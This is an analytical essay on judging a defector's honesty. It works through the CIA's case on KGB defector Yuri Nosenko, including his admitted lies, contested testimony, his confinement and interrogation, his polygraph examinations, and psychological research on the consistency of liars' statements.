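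Part of his explanation is an admission of embellishment rather than honest error, because a man who exaggerates his importance after several whiskies usually has some idea that he is doing it. He also gave this account sixteen years later, to a sympathetic questioner, when his reputation was at stake. The CIA's own record that he arrived half-drunk at the second meeting supports his account of that occasion, but it does not show which of his statements the drink affected.

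The evidence that Nosenko had a poor memory came from a psychological profile dated 24 June 1964. According to Hart, Nosenko scored 7 on memory in the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, where the average was 10. Hart called this "well below the normal level" and said memory was the weakest aspect of Nosenko's intelligence. He concluded that any of Nosenko's testimony could be expected to contain errors because of his memory alone.

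Hart did not say which part of the test he meant, but it was most likely digit span, in which the examiner reads out strings of numbers and the person repeats them, first in the same order and then backwards. The standard deviation on each part of the Wechsler scale is 3, so a score of 7 is one standard deviation below average. Roughly one adult in six scores that low or lower, so the score is lowish but does not indicate a damaged memory.

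Digit span measures how much a person can hold in mind for a few seconds. John Marks's book *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* describes how the psychologist John Gittinger gave the Wechsler test to hospital patients who had worked in kitchens. He noticed that short-order cooks, who had to keep track of a stream of complicated orders, tended to do well on digit span, while dishwashers tended to do badly. A man with a low score might have been a poor short-order cook, but the score is very weak evidence about whether he could remember which department he had worked in and who his chief was.

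The circumstances weaken the result further. Nosenko had been confined for less than three months, and anxiety makes it harder to concentrate on a string of numbers. Hart acknowledged that nobody could say how Nosenko would have scored under more normal conditions. If the examiner read the numbers in English, the language would have been another handicap.

A generally bad memory is too convenient an explanation because it can account for any mistake. If that were the cause, an officer would expect gaps and mistakes throughout a source's account, whether or not the source had anything to gain from them. Nosenko was reliable about the code-clerk operations but lied about when he joined the KGB, and a score on a memory test cannot explain that difference.

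### Practising on Hart

Hart's testimony is good practice for sorting discrepancies. He had spent about six months studying the case full-time with four assistants, he spoke from notes, and nobody took him for a Soviet agent. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst who also defended Nosenko, covered much of the same material in "Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment" (1987). Their accounts differ on some simple figures, and Hart's testimony also conflicts with itself and with the study he had led.

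| Subject | Hart's testimony | The conflicting version |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones in the embassy that were still live | 42 | 47 (Heuer) |
| Length of the agreed report against Nosenko | 446 pages | 407 pages (Heuer) |
| Errors that Deryabin reported in the transcripts | 150 | "A large number", with nine major examples (CIA) |
| End of the solitary confinement | August 1967 | Early October 1967, counting Hart's own 1,277 days from 4 April 1964 |
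| Date of the first polygraph examination | 1962, in a passing remark | 4 April 1964, in Hart's own detailed description |

Hart's disagreements with Heuer are not contradictions in the strict sense, since they are between two people. Either man may have accurately copied a figure from a document that was wrong. They may also have counted microphones that were live on different days, or counted the report's pages with and without its attachments. Hart said he was giving the number of pages from memory. The quickest way to settle both counts would be to find the technicians' report on the embassy for the microphones and check the last page of the report whose length is disputed.

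The two dates for the end of the confinement contradict each other. Hart added "if my memory serves me correctly" when he gave the month, so he knew his answer was uncertain. He also said that the Office of Security had taken over the case in August 1967, and he may have mistakenly given that date for the end of the confinement. His mention of a 1962 polygraph looks like a slip of the tongue, because he had already described the 1964 examination at length. It could also be a stenographer's mistake, since the printed record of the hearing misspells Wechsler as "Wexler".

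The figures for Deryabin's errors may be compatible, since he could have counted 150 and described only the nine worst. Hart said he was speaking from memory on this point too, but thought his memory was accurate.

All five discrepancies are about numbers or dates, where honest witnesses often go wrong, and none of them affects whether the microphones existed or the CIA locked Nosenko up. It still matters whom each mistake would help. Hart was defending Nosenko and criticising how the CIA had treated him, so a lower number of microphones and an earlier end to the confinement would both have weakened his case slightly. The mistake about the report's length helped nobody. The figure of 150 did suit his argument, because it made the transcripts look worse, so a committee member with time for only one question about these figures should have asked him where he got that one.

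## Finding the personal reasons a genuine source exaggerates or lies

Nosenko admitted that he knew some of the dates he gave for joining the KGB were false. Memory research cannot explain an admitted lie, so an officer has to find out what the source hoped to gain and whether he would have had the same reason to lie even if no hostile service had sent him.

### What a genuine source stands to gain

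A defector may exaggerate or lie because he doubts that the truth will persuade strangers to accept him. When Nosenko approached the Americans in Geneva in 1962, he offered to sell two pieces of information and said he needed money because he had overspent on one or two wild evenings. In late 1967 he told Solie that he could have covered the debt in other ways, and wrote that the sale had been "a real show". By his account, he had thought the Americans would turn away a KGB counterintelligence officer who simply wanted to give them information. Solie found this consistent with Nosenko's behavior in 1962, when he asked for very little money and almost immediately gave more information than he had offered. If Nosenko was telling the truth in 1967, he had exaggerated his greed because he thought the Americans would find that motive easier to believe.

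A source also has to stay useful, because what he knows goes out of date while he still depends on the service. Nosenko seems to have thought about this before he left. When a superior wanted a list of the agents his department had recruited, Nosenko widened the request before passing it on to his section chiefs, so that he would have "pieces of information to give CIA". He then carried their reports to Geneva. This worry can lead a source both to collect real secrets and to exaggerate his own part in them.

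Most people also have something in their past they would rather leave out, and Nosenko had a good deal. The KGB had turned him down in 1950. In 1954 it punished him with 15 days' arrest for using a cover passport at a clinic when he had a venereal disease. A year later his superiors wrote that he was unsuited to the department that worked against Americans. Solie thought that both naval intelligence and the KGB would probably have dismissed Nosenko if his father had not been Minister of Shipbuilding, and that Nosenko was reluctant to admit this, "perhaps even to himself". In 1962 he was already telling the CIA that he had chosen a naval post in the Far East so that nobody would think he was taking advantage of his father's position.

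A plant may have the same worries and vanity, so finding a personal motive shows only that the source could have lied for personal reasons. The officer still has to check whether the motive fits the particular falsehood.

### The lies Nosenko admitted

Two CIA documents from 1968 reach opposite conclusions about these lies. In February, the officers who thought Nosenko was a plant completed their final case against him, *The Examination of the Bona Fides of a KGB Defector*. In October, Solie, who had interviewed Nosenko again on friendlier terms, concluded that he was genuine and that the lies were no longer "of material significance". The fullest list of the awards is in *Nosenko's KGB Career*.

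| Subject | False statement | What he later admitted | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall telegram | On 4 February 1964 the KGB ordered him back to Moscow | No telegram came | To hasten his defection |
| Rank | Lieutenant colonel | Captain | To seem more important |
| Awards | The Order of the Red Star, a ten-year service medal and five commendations | No KGB awards at all | None for the awards in particular |
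| Date of joining the KGB | 1952 | Mid-March 1953 | A failed examination; later, an earlier rejection by the KGB |
| Part in operations | A leading role in several cases, and a close friendship with his chief | A smaller role or none | To seem more important |

Nosenko's motive is clearest in his story about the telegram. He said he went to the KGB's Geneva office twice on the morning of 4 February. According to him, there were no messages the first time, but the second time there was a telegram ordering him home at once for a conference on tourism. He told his CIA contact about it and defected that day. He kept to this story throughout the interrogations of 1964 and 1965, but in October 1966 he signed a statement that he had invented the telegram because he was nervous and afraid that the KGB might notice his contacts with the Americans.

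An agent who stays at his post is usually worth more to a service than one who leaves it, so the CIA had reason to ask Nosenko to wait. It could hardly ask that of a man with orders to fly home, so lying about such orders would have been a good way to avoid that delay. Nosenko's signed confession to the lie is weak evidence because he had been in custody for two and a half years, but he gave the same answer in August 1968, ten months after his confinement ended.

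His reason for claiming a higher rank is also easy to see. According to Solie, practically every deputy chief of a department in Nosenko's directorate was at least a lieutenant colonel, so a captain in that job would have looked odd. In the CIA's February study, his critics used the lower rank against him, arguing that the KGB would presumably have promoted a captain as he took on more senior posts. Solie replied that rank and post did not always rise together. Promotion from captain to major raised pay by only twenty rubles a month, the same as moving from senior case officer to deputy chief of a section, and a major who ran a section earned more than a lieutenant colonel who was only a senior case officer. His critics also had a report that fits a captain quite well, in which a Soviet source said that Nosenko had been deputy to a department chief despite his junior rank because General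 Oleg Gribanov, the head of the directorate, had used his influence.

Nobody seems to have got a separate explanation for the awards, but one of them fits the false date. Nosenko said he received a medal in 1962 for ten years of irreproachable service. If he joined the KGB in March 1953, he could not have completed ten years there until 1963, although his earlier time in naval intelligence may have counted. A source who changes one date may have to change others to match, and an interrogator can then mistake the consequences of one lie for several independent lies.

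Nosenko's claims about General Gribanov were more elaborate. After defecting, he said that Gribanov had written him the best possible fitness report, had joined him in recruiting an American embassy officer, and had gone carousing with him and women Nosenko provided. Under interrogation, Nosenko admitted that Gribanov had written none of his fitness reports and that he had played no active part in the attempt to recruit the officer. He could remember only two of the evenings out, and only one in any detail.

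Nosenko had treated operations in much the same way. In 1962 he claimed to have personally put a Polish woman on a train from Moscow to Warsaw so she could seduce and compromise an American code clerk. He later said a subordinate was the only KGB officer in contact with her. He had also claimed that a KGB technician on the train reported to him the day after it reached Warsaw, but later thought he might only have read the technician's report when he got back from a trip to Cuba. The travel dates fit this revised account, and the code clerk did make the journey. Nosenko may have known about a real operation and exaggerated his own role in it.

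There are similar stories from his youth. He said that a jealous naval officer had shot him in the hand and that he had protected the man by calling the wound self-inflicted. He also said that he had shot himself by accident, and another source had heard that he did it to avoid the front. In their February study, the CIA officers who thought he was a plant still accepted his identity and the substance of his early life, after "allowing for exaggerated claims of boyhood heroics". They could have considered more seriously whether he still exaggerated as an adult.

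### Why the false date is harder to explain

When Nosenko moved the date he gave for joining the KGB back to 1952, he also changed the year he said he finished his studies at the Institute of International Relations from 1950 to 1949. When interrogators challenged him in April 1964, he said he had failed the examination in Marxism-Leninism, received his diploma a year late, and had not wanted to mention it. In October 1966 he said instead that the KGB had rejected him in 1950 because he was an average student and a heavy drinker, and that he had thought the CIA would not believe the KGB had later accepted him.

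Both embarrassments may be real. But failing the examination, the reason Solie accepted, would explain a whole year's shift only if the course lasted four years and Nosenko's classmates graduated in 1949. In the autobiography attached to Solie's own report, Nosenko wrote that he was a fifth-year student in the spring of 1950, failed the examination that year and passed it by October. By this account he lost only a few months, and he could have truthfully given 1950 as his graduation year without revealing the failure. The critics had noticed the problem and listed four versions of his studies, two with a four-year course and two with a five-year course. Solie does not seem to have settled which was right, so the explanation he accepted is incomplete.

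Nosenko's false entry date of 1952 looks improvised. He always said he owed his job to General Bogdan Kobulov, a friend of his father's, but in 1952 Kobulov was working in East Germany and had no position in state security. Kobulov returned to power only in March 1953, a few days after Stalin's death. The false date therefore undermined the only part of Nosenko's story that explained how such a poor candidate had got in. A service preparing a legend could have checked Kobulov's career and would probably have avoided that mistake.

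Deryabin, the defector who had checked the tapes, had a more serious objection. He told the CIA that Nosenko could not have joined in March 1953 as he described. The personnel office was being reorganised, the usual checks took much longer than a month, and the service did not accept people who had had tuberculosis, as Nosenko said he had. Nosenko's former father-in-law was also in prison. If Deryabin was right, Nosenko's changes to the dates hid something more important than a bad mark.

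Solie answered that Kobulov was first deputy to Lavrentiy Beriya, the minister in charge of state security, and could have got the rules waived. That is quite plausible for the Soviet Union in 1953, but it is nearly impossible to test, because a powerful patron's influence could explain any missing form or medical examination. The failed examination remains a possible motive for the lie, but it is much less convincing than the motive for inventing the telegram.

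### The travel document

A source who boasts does not control what his service writes about him on its forms. The papers Nosenko brought to Geneva in 1964 included a KGB travel authorisation that gave his rank as lieutenant colonel. It was for a trip to Gorky in December 1963, which he said he made to help search for Aleksandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer who had passed secret papers to an American tourist.

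Bagley and others who thought Nosenko was a plant saw the rank on this form as official support for a lie. Their argument is strong. If Nosenko was a captain, his own directorate had the records to prove it and should not have got his rank wrong by two grades. The mistake also matched the rank he falsely claimed to the CIA. He then carried the form to Geneva, where only Americans were likely to be impressed by it. All this is easy to explain if the KGB filled in the form to support a legend in which a lieutenant colonel was deputy chief of a department. On this view, Nosenko gave up the rank when his interrogators broke his story, and he blamed a colleague's mistake because he still had to explain the form.

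Other informants seemed to strengthen the case. In the February study, the critics argued that Nosenko could not simply have invented his rank, Gribanov's patronage or the telegram, because other sources had commented on them. Edward Jay Epstein wrote in *Legend* (1978) that one of these sources was "Fedora", a KGB officer at the United Nations who informed for the FBI and had confirmed both the rank and the telegram. If there was no telegram, Fedora had given the FBI false confirmation of it.

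Nosenko told Solie that Mikhail Kashperov, the duty officer that Sunday, had put the wrong rank on the form. He said officers had to hand in such forms only when they claimed travel expenses, and he had not claimed his. He admitted that he had brought the form to Geneva because of the rank on it.

This reply is better than it may first appear. Almost all deputy chiefs of department were lieutenant colonels or above, so a duty officer who knew Nosenko's post could have filled in the usual rank without checking. Nosenko's motive for keeping the form also explains most of the coincidence, since he may have claimed the rank because the form supported it, and left behind any paper that showed him as a captain. An officer could test this against the 1962 tapes. If Nosenko was already calling himself a lieutenant colonel then, eighteen months before the trip to Gorky, he did not get the idea from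 the form. The officer could also check a calendar to see whether the form's date was a Sunday.

But the reply depends on Nosenko's word. Nobody at the CIA could ask Kashperov, and Solie himself expected readers to feel "at least a degree of skepticism". In August 1968 a polygraph examiner asked Nosenko whether the rank was only Kashperov's mistake. Nosenko said yes, and the examiner saw no sign of deception. In the same series of tests, though, Nosenko denied intentionally exaggerating his association with Gribanov. The examiner again saw no sign of deception, although Nosenko had already retracted several claims about Gribanov. Perhaps Nosenko took the question to cover only his recent statements. In any case, the polygraph does little to support his story about the form.

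Solie also argued that the KGB would have given a plant something more substantial, such as a document that supported one of his claimed posts. This argument has some force, but any clumsy plant could be cleared on the grounds that a competent service would have done better. It seems more important that Nosenko harmed himself by giving up the rank he had claimed. He had a KGB form to back it up and could have stuck to it. Admitting that he was a captain made his claim to be a deputy chief of department look less likely, and his critics used the admission to attack that claim.

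Fedora's confirmation of the telegram is harder to explain than the travel document. An officer in New York was unlikely to have seen a telegram sent to Geneva, so at best Fedora was repeating what colleagues had told him. Rumours spread after a defection, and one might have been that Moscow had just recalled the traitor. But it would be quite a coincidence if that rumour matched a story Nosenko had invented for the CIA. Kashperov's mistake is plausible enough that the travel document does not prove the KGB sent Nosenko, but a fair assessment has to count both the document and Fedora's remarks against Nosenko.

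### Other sources who mixed truth and falsehood

Michal Goleniewski was a Polish intelligence officer who began writing anonymously to the Americans in 1958 and defected in Berlin in January 1961. His leads helped expose George Blake and a Soviet spy ring at the British naval research base in Portland, and British courts convicted them within months. Goleniewski later claimed to be Alexei, the son of Tsar Nicholas II, whom the Bolsheviks had shot in 1918. Alexei would have been 56 when Goleniewski defected, about eighteen years older than Goleniewski was according to his papers, and DNA tests have since identified Alexei's remains.

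Goleniewski may have come to believe his claim to be the Tsar's son, in which case he was not lying. If he knew it was false, it was an extraordinary embellishment. Either way, the claim does not affect the case against Blake, who confessed. But it does affect how much an officer should trust Goleniewski's later allegations, which he made after losing access to Polish files, when he could be less sure of his facts. Sorting his statements by date is more useful than deciding whether he was reliable.

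Shin Dong-hyuk, who escaped from North Korea in 2005, hid painful parts of his past. Blaine Harden told his story in *Escape from Camp 14* (2012). Shin at first concealed that he had informed on his mother and brother, whom the guards then executed, and he admitted it to Harden only after many interviews. In January 2015 he made further corrections. Many of the events he had placed in Camp 14 had happened in Camp 18, where conditions were less harsh. He had been 20, not 13, when guards tortured him, and he had left out two earlier escapes. He said he had found parts of his past too painful to relive and had not thought the changed details mattered.

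Shin's scars are consistent with torture, and many other former prisoners have described the camps. A United Nations commission of inquiry had heard more than 300 witnesses, so its findings about North Korea did not depend on him. The North Korean government nevertheless used his corrections to attack the commission's report. Shin had told the false details to protect himself, but they ended up helping the state he was accusing. An officer asking whose purpose a lie served has to consider what the speaker wanted when he told it, as well as who benefited later.

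Solie suspected that another man in the Nosenko case, Boris Belitskiy, had also lied to protect himself, in his case to the KGB. The CIA had recruited Belitskiy, a Soviet citizen, in Brussels in 1958. Nosenko described him as a KGB agent whom the Americans had recruited in London in 1960 or 1961, and his critics held the discrepancy against him. Solie thought Nosenko might be accurately repeating what the KGB believed, since Belitskiy could have told the KGB about his contacts in London but hidden the three years before them. When Belitskiy met CIA officers in Geneva in 1962, he insisted that anyone they sent to him in Russia should not know his true relationship with the agency and that no message should mention earlier meetings. These precautions would make sense if he was hiding his past from the KGB. Solie treated this explanation only as a possibility, but if it was right, Nosenko made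 an honest error because Belitskiy had deceived the KGB.

### Marks of a personal lie, and where they fail

A personal lie usually makes the speaker look better or protects him from something. All the lies Nosenko admitted fit this description. But a legend may flatter a plant too, because his service wants him to seem important enough to know secrets. As with the captain who called himself a major, the officer can ask what else depends on the claim. Nothing Nosenko reported about the KGB depended on his claim to the Order of the Red Star, but much more depended on whether he had really supervised the work against American code clerks.

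A lie told for personal reasons should also not particularly tend to make the listener believe what the hostile service wants him to believe. The awards pass this test easily. The telegram is less clear, because it hurried the CIA into accepting Nosenko, and a service sending a plant would want that too. His claims to wide knowledge are more troubling. He was sure that the KGB had recruited only two people at the American embassy in Moscow between 1953 and the end of 1963, which was reassuring to the Americans and would have suited the KGB very well if it was protecting a third.

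Nosenko had spent only about four of those years in the department that worked against the embassy. For the other years, he relied on his belief that friends there would have told him "something". Solie knew of no recruitment that contradicted him, but refused to treat his opinion as proof. This assurance could come from a sincere but overconfident man or from a plant following orders. The test is also hard to apply when the officer does not know what the hostile service is trying to hide.

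People often give up a personal lie when they no longer need it. Nosenko still had a reason to keep to the telegram story after it had got him out of Geneva, because his interrogators were treating his admissions as evidence that he was a plant. His keeping to it for more than two and a half years therefore counts against him less than it seems to. An admission is better evidence of candour when it harms the speaker's own case. Nosenko's admission about his rank is better evidence than his admission about the medals, because it weakened his claim to a senior post, while the one about the medals did little further damage to his story.

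Even a damaging admission cannot clear a source, since a plant may confess to small lies to protect a large one. Bagley (1978), in *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley*, also accepted that a plant might add his own boasts to the story he had learned. Bagley thought boasting alone could not explain what Nosenko said about Oswald, because Nosenko took back a few minor lies in detention but refused to change that account. This is a reasonable argument, since Nosenko had plenty of time and good reason to withdraw an exaggeration. But a source may also refuse to withdraw a statement because he believes it, and the statement may be true.

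## Questioning the source again

Officers usually ask a source about a statement again when they cannot tell whether he is sticking to it out of honesty or under orders. This helps only if honest and deceptive sources are likely to answer differently.

Suppose a defector says he was at the table in a restaurant when his chief recruited a foreign engineer. He may be telling the truth, or he may be embellishing, having only read the report of the dinner. He may also be a plant who was at the dinner and whose service has told him to lie about what the engineer agreed to. If the officer says, "Tell me again what happened," the defector can repeat last week's answer in all three cases. If the officer asks who sat facing the door, the embellisher will probably have to make something up, because few reports would include that, but the plant can answer as easily as an honest man. The question may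 show whether the source was at the dinner, but not whether a hostile service sent him.

### Why a liar's story may not change

When the psychologists Leif Strömwall and Pär Anders Granhag surveyed police officers, prosecutors and judges, between 72% and 82% of each group said truthful people's stories were more consistent than liars'. But people often disagree about whether a story is consistent. *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 125 people watched three interviews with the same suspect. Of the 78 who based their judgement on consistency, 38 thought his story had stayed the same and 40 thought it had changed.

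In 1999 Granhag and Strömwall proposed that liars repeat their earlier account while truth-tellers reconstruct theirs from memory. A liar knows that a changed story looks bad, so he memorises what he said in the first interview and repeats it. A truthful person expects to be believed, so he takes less trouble and recalls the event afresh each time, and some details drop out while others appear. If they are right, the liar's account may well be more consistent than the truthful person's.

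Most of their experiments fit this idea. In a 2003 experiment, pairs of people either had lunch together or spent half an hour inventing a lunch, and an interviewer then questioned each person alone twice. The experimenters found only three contradictions in all the statements. Liars and truth-tellers repeated and dropped details at similar rates, but truth-tellers added more. Lying partners also agreed with each other more than truthful partners did. In a 2005 experiment, children aged 11 who had watched a magician dropped and added more details between interviews than children who had only imagined the show.

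A 2002 experiment was a partial exception. Witnesses to a staged violent incident gave three accounts over 11 days, and those who lied to protect the attackers added more details than those who told the truth. The truthful witnesses had been able to prepare at length, which may have made their accounts unusually steady.

Cover stories about future plans can also be as consistent as honest accounts. In a later experiment, 60 people described their intentions in three interviews. Some told the truth and others used a cover story to hide a mock crime, but both groups repeated, dropped and added details in very similar ways.

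### Questions a liar has not prepared for

In 2009, Aldert Vrij, Ronald Fisher and their colleagues interviewed pairs of people who had eaten at a restaurant together and pairs who only pretended they had. When asked what they had done there, the lying pairs agreed with each other as much as the truthful pairs did. But when asked where they had sat in relation to the front door, or who had finished eating first, the lying pairs contradicted each other more than the truthful pairs did. In a 2011 experiment, the researchers asked people about the layout of a restaurant and then had them draw it. The liars' drawings matched their spoken answers less closely than the truth-tellers' drawings did.

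Leins, Fisher and Vrij tried a similar idea across two interviews in 2012. Some participants carried out small tasks in a room, such as turning on a radio and completing a puzzle, and others only claimed to have done so. In each interview, they either described where the objects were or sketched the room. The truth-tellers were highly consistent even when they had to switch between speaking and sketching, but the liars were much less consistent when they had to switch. A person who has been in the room can draw on his memory of how it looked, whereas a liar mostly has to remember his earlier answer and convert it into a different form.

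Fisher and colleagues explain the conflict between the two groups of studies by three differences in how the experimenters ran them:

- **Rehearsal.** Granhag and Strömwall usually gave liars time to prepare but not truth-tellers. Vrij and Fisher gave it to both.
- **Anticipated questions.** Granhag and Strömwall asked what had happened, which any liar would expect. Vrij and Fisher asked about side details, such as where the waiter had stood.
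- **Repeated wording.** Granhag and Strömwall usually asked the same questions in both interviews, so a liar could reuse his answers. Vrij and Fisher changed them.

There is some direct evidence that liars rehearse more. In a 2011 experiment by Cahill, Fisher and Rivard, people who were about to describe a real or invented visit to a campus bookshop spent five minutes in a waiting room with a book of cartoons they could rate. The liars rated fewer cartoons and more often said they had been rehearsing. But the two groups of studies differed in all three respects at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. The sketching experiment is more informative here because it changed the form of the question but kept the subject the same.

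### How large the difference is

The 2014 systematic review by Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, which Hudson and colleagues cite, found that liars in ordinary interviews were usually at least as consistent as truth-tellers. Unexpected questions made liars less consistent, but the differences were only small to medium. Hudson and colleagues asked 17 people to describe a memorable event, real or invented, and to describe it again a week later. They found no significant difference between liars and truth-tellers in repetitions, omissions, reminiscences or contradictions, but with so few people they could easily have missed a modest one.

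*What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a newer set of four meta-analyses, combines 257 results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The researchers measure each difference between truth-tellers and liars as *g*, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column below converts *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller would be more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A value of 50% means the groups' averages don't differ.

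| What the researchers compared | *g* | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| The same person's statements at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39, not statistically significant | 61% |
| A statement and other evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

For successive statements by one person, the results were nearly ten times as probable if liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent as if they differed. This average combines different interview styles, so switching to sketches may still have an effect. But an officer who asks the same question in March and May will probably learn almost nothing about the source's honesty from whether the two answers match.

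Comparing a statement with other evidence works much better, especially when the interviewer reveals the evidence late or gradually. In a 2005 experiment, some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop, while others moved the briefcase when looking for a film. The interviewer had evidence, such as fingerprints on the briefcase, that fitted both activities. Thieves who heard about this evidence at the start could make up an innocent reason for touching the briefcase. They were more likely to contradict the evidence if the interviewer held it back and asked what they had done in the shop. In 2006, police trainees who had learned this method judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained colleagues.

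In one experiment, unexpected questions did not help interviewers spot liars better than chance. People who read the transcripts afterwards judged the answers to unexpected questions more accurately, especially when the questions were about space and time. An officer may therefore do better to ask the questions, keep the recording and judge the answers later.

### From student liars to trained agents

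Students in these experiments lie because researchers ask them to, usually about something trivial and after little preparation, and they lose almost nothing if caught. A planted source may have rehearsed for months with officers who tried to guess every question, and he may fear prison if he fails. We don't know how he would react to a request for a sketch.

*Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* (Melis, Ursino and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to learning a legend. Thirty of the 60 participants memorised the biographical details of a fictitious person. These liars were slower to answer unexpected questions and made more mistakes. But a good legend mostly follows the agent's real life, so a plant who went to the school he names can sketch the playground when asked.

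Embellishers also mix truth with falsehood. A man who worked down the corridor from his chief can describe the office in detail and still lie about having attended a meeting there. To expose the lie, the officer would have to ask about something only people at the meeting would have noticed.

The laboratory interviews also took place minutes, days or at most a few weeks after the event, but a defector may be describing something that happened ten years ago. After so long, honest people are often inconsistent about places and other side details, the same details that the unexpected questions cover. An officer could allow for this by asking similar questions about an undisputed event from the same year. If the source can't remember where people sat at his own wedding, his trouble remembering the engineer's dinner is weak evidence of deception.

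Nosenko showed how well a source can hold to a false story. In May 1965 a CIA psychologist questioned him for fourteen days about his life up to 1953. According to the CIA's written case against him, the questioning was relaxed, although Nosenko was still a prisoner. He made relatively few changes to his earlier story, but he described in detail some incidents that he later admitted were untrue. His consistency and detail did not prove that he was telling the truth, or that the KGB had written the story for him, since he could have rehearsed his own boasts.

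### Questioning Nosenko to break him

By then Nosenko had been in confinement for more than a year. Hart told the House committee that the CIA's aim was to make him confess to being a KGB agent, not to find out what he knew. Interrogators questioned him on only 292 of his 1,277 days in confinement. On the other 77% of days, they left him with nothing to do, which the officers in charge justified as extra pressure.

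The CIA modelled Nosenko's treatment on how the KGB had treated Frederick Barghoorn, an American professor it held in Moscow in 1963. Guards watched Nosenko day and night but had orders not to talk to him or smile. He had to get up at six and could not lie down until ten at night. At first he had nothing to read, and the guards wore earphones when they watched television so he could not hear it.

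These conditions are bad for memory and concentration, and interrogators who held gaps in his knowledge against him gave him a reason to guess. If a source guesses that a meeting took place in March, hears that this is a lie and tries April, the file will contain a contradiction and a note that he changed his story when challenged. Either an honest man or a liar might have done this because nobody would accept "I don't know", so the discrepancy does not help to tell them apart.

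Something like this may have happened with Nosenko's account of his KGB entry questionnaire. In 1962 he said he had not needed to complete one. In August 1965, when Deryabin questioned him closely about his entry, he said he had filled in a form of four to six pages at home and handed in two copies. Deryabin, a former KGB personnel officer, said that the real form had 16 pages, that applicants submitted one copy, and that nobody could take it home. According to the CIA study, Nosenko implied in April 1966 that there had been no questionnaire after all.

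Nosenko may have invented the form because Deryabin plainly thought there must have been one. A man who had never joined the KGB might have done so for the same reason. But the pressure did not make Nosenko agree with everything. He insisted that the KGB had been organised in late 1954 or early 1955, even after Deryabin correctly told him he was a year off. A wish to please Deryabin cannot explain that mistake.

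Pressure can also make a correction look like another deception. When Nosenko admitted that he had invented the recall telegram, he contradicted his earlier story. An interrogator who only counts changes in a source's story will hold such an admission against him, even though he is now telling the truth.

Nosenko's interrogators also seem to have been unable to imagine an answer that would help him. According to the CIA's 1976 reinvestigation, they prepared a summary of the case for Golitsyn, the earlier defector whose warnings had started the suspicion, and in it called the first interrogations "daily support for our conviction" that the KGB had sent Nosenko. They could have tested that conviction by writing down, before each session, which answers would count against it.

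### Solie's friendlier interviews

Solie began interviewing Nosenko for the Office of Security on 30 October 1967. He had known about the case since 1962 but had never met Nosenko. Nosenko was apprehensive at first and did not like to make definite statements on subjects that had caused trouble before. According to Solie, this reluctance disappeared when Nosenko realised that his interviewer would not dispute what he said without good reason.

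Nosenko also wrote about 60 memoranda, most of them in the first six months. Four contained alphabetical lists with remarks on about 1,875 KGB officers, 100 KGB agents, 35 officers of Soviet military intelligence and 400 other Soviet citizens. By October 1968 the interviews had produced about 7,000 pages of transcripts and related material, and the FBI had used the new information to question a number of Americans.

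This was a better way to learn what Nosenko knew, and it gave his questioners much more to check. A plant could learn a long list of real names, but other sources could confirm or contradict each name and career he gave. The experiments suggest that comparing his answers with other sources is far more useful than checking whether he told his life story the same way twice.

The friendly method has a serious weakness of its own, because a source who meets little resistance can build one coherent story and keep to it. By 1967 Nosenko had learned over the years that the CIA doubted his account of the dates, the rank and the telegram, and he had had plenty of time to think about how to explain them. If his new explanations fitted together, they may have been true, or he may have worked on them. Some of Solie's questions may have been new, but the main subjects could hardly have surprised him.

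Solie also wrote the verdict after conducting the interviews himself. An interviewer who has spent a year winning a man's trust may find it hard to decide that the man has deceived him. Other officers could read the transcripts, which was a useful safeguard, but Solie reached his verdict before the CIA had fully processed a considerable part of the material. He did not expect the remaining work to change his conclusions much, and he may have been right, but a reader in 1968 could not yet tell.

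### The three polygraph examinations

Nosenko's examiners used a polygraph method that compares a person's physical reactions to questions about the case with his reactions to control questions on other matters, which he will probably answer with a lie. The examiner takes a stronger reaction to the case questions as a sign of deception. Fear and exhaustion can make the comparison unreliable.

The CIA used its first examination of Nosenko, on 4 April 1964, largely to frighten him. The examiner attached a device to Nosenko, called it an electroencephalograph and said it would read his brainwaves. He also had instructions to tell Nosenko that he had failed, whatever the result. The report to the CIA's leaders mentioned significant reactions but left out these circumstances.

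The second series ran from 18 to 28 October 1966. Hart told the committee that Nosenko had spent 28 hours and 29 minutes on the machine, and that the examiner left him strapped to the chair during breaks, once for four hours. The examiner had also called him a fanatic and told him his future was "zero".

Hart quoted a memorandum, mostly in Bagley's handwriting, in which one aim was to collect details for "fabricating an ostensible Nosenko confession". Hart argued that the officers had never intended the polygraph tests to be valid. The fuller text in the CIA's reinvestigation makes this less certain, because it also lists obtaining "any valid results" as an aim. But the memorandum described the polygraph as an interrogation tool, to be used for whatever extra pressure it offered. It is hard to see how a test could both put a man under as much stress as possible and accurately measure his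 reactions to particular questions.

The House Select Committee on Assassinations hired a private polygraph examiner, Richard Arther, to review Yuri Nosenko's polygraph charts. In *The Analysis of Yuri Nosenko's Polygraph Examination*, Arther (1979) concluded that the test of 18 October 1966 was the most valid on the subject of Oswald. The examiner who gave that test had asked specific questions about Oswald on the first day, before Nosenko could tire. Without knowing which questions were which, Arther judged that the responses to ten of the 32 questions about Oswald showed signs of lying. In one of those responses, Nosenko had denied receiving special instructions about what to tell the Americans.

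The CIA rejected Arther's conclusion because of the long sessions and the hostile examiner. Hart also said that Arther had refused to look at the agency's own evaluations, but the HSCA's counsel told the committee that Arther said he had read everything the CIA offered him. The complaint about long sessions is weaker for the Oswald questions. By Hart's account, Nosenko spent only two hours on the polygraph on the first day and nearly seven on the second.

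Arther's own standards also weaken his conclusion. He criticised the 1964 examination for including more than 50 questions about the case, and cited a textbook that recommended no more than three. By that standard, 32 questions about Oswald were also far too many. Nosenko had by then been in solitary confinement for two and a half years, so good wording could not have made the test normal.

The third examination took place on 2 and 6 August 1968. The examiner put about 60 relevant questions to Nosenko over the two days, found no signs of deception, and judged him "substantially truthful". Nosenko was cooperative, and nobody was trying to frighten him. The examiner ended the first day's session to avoid tiring him.

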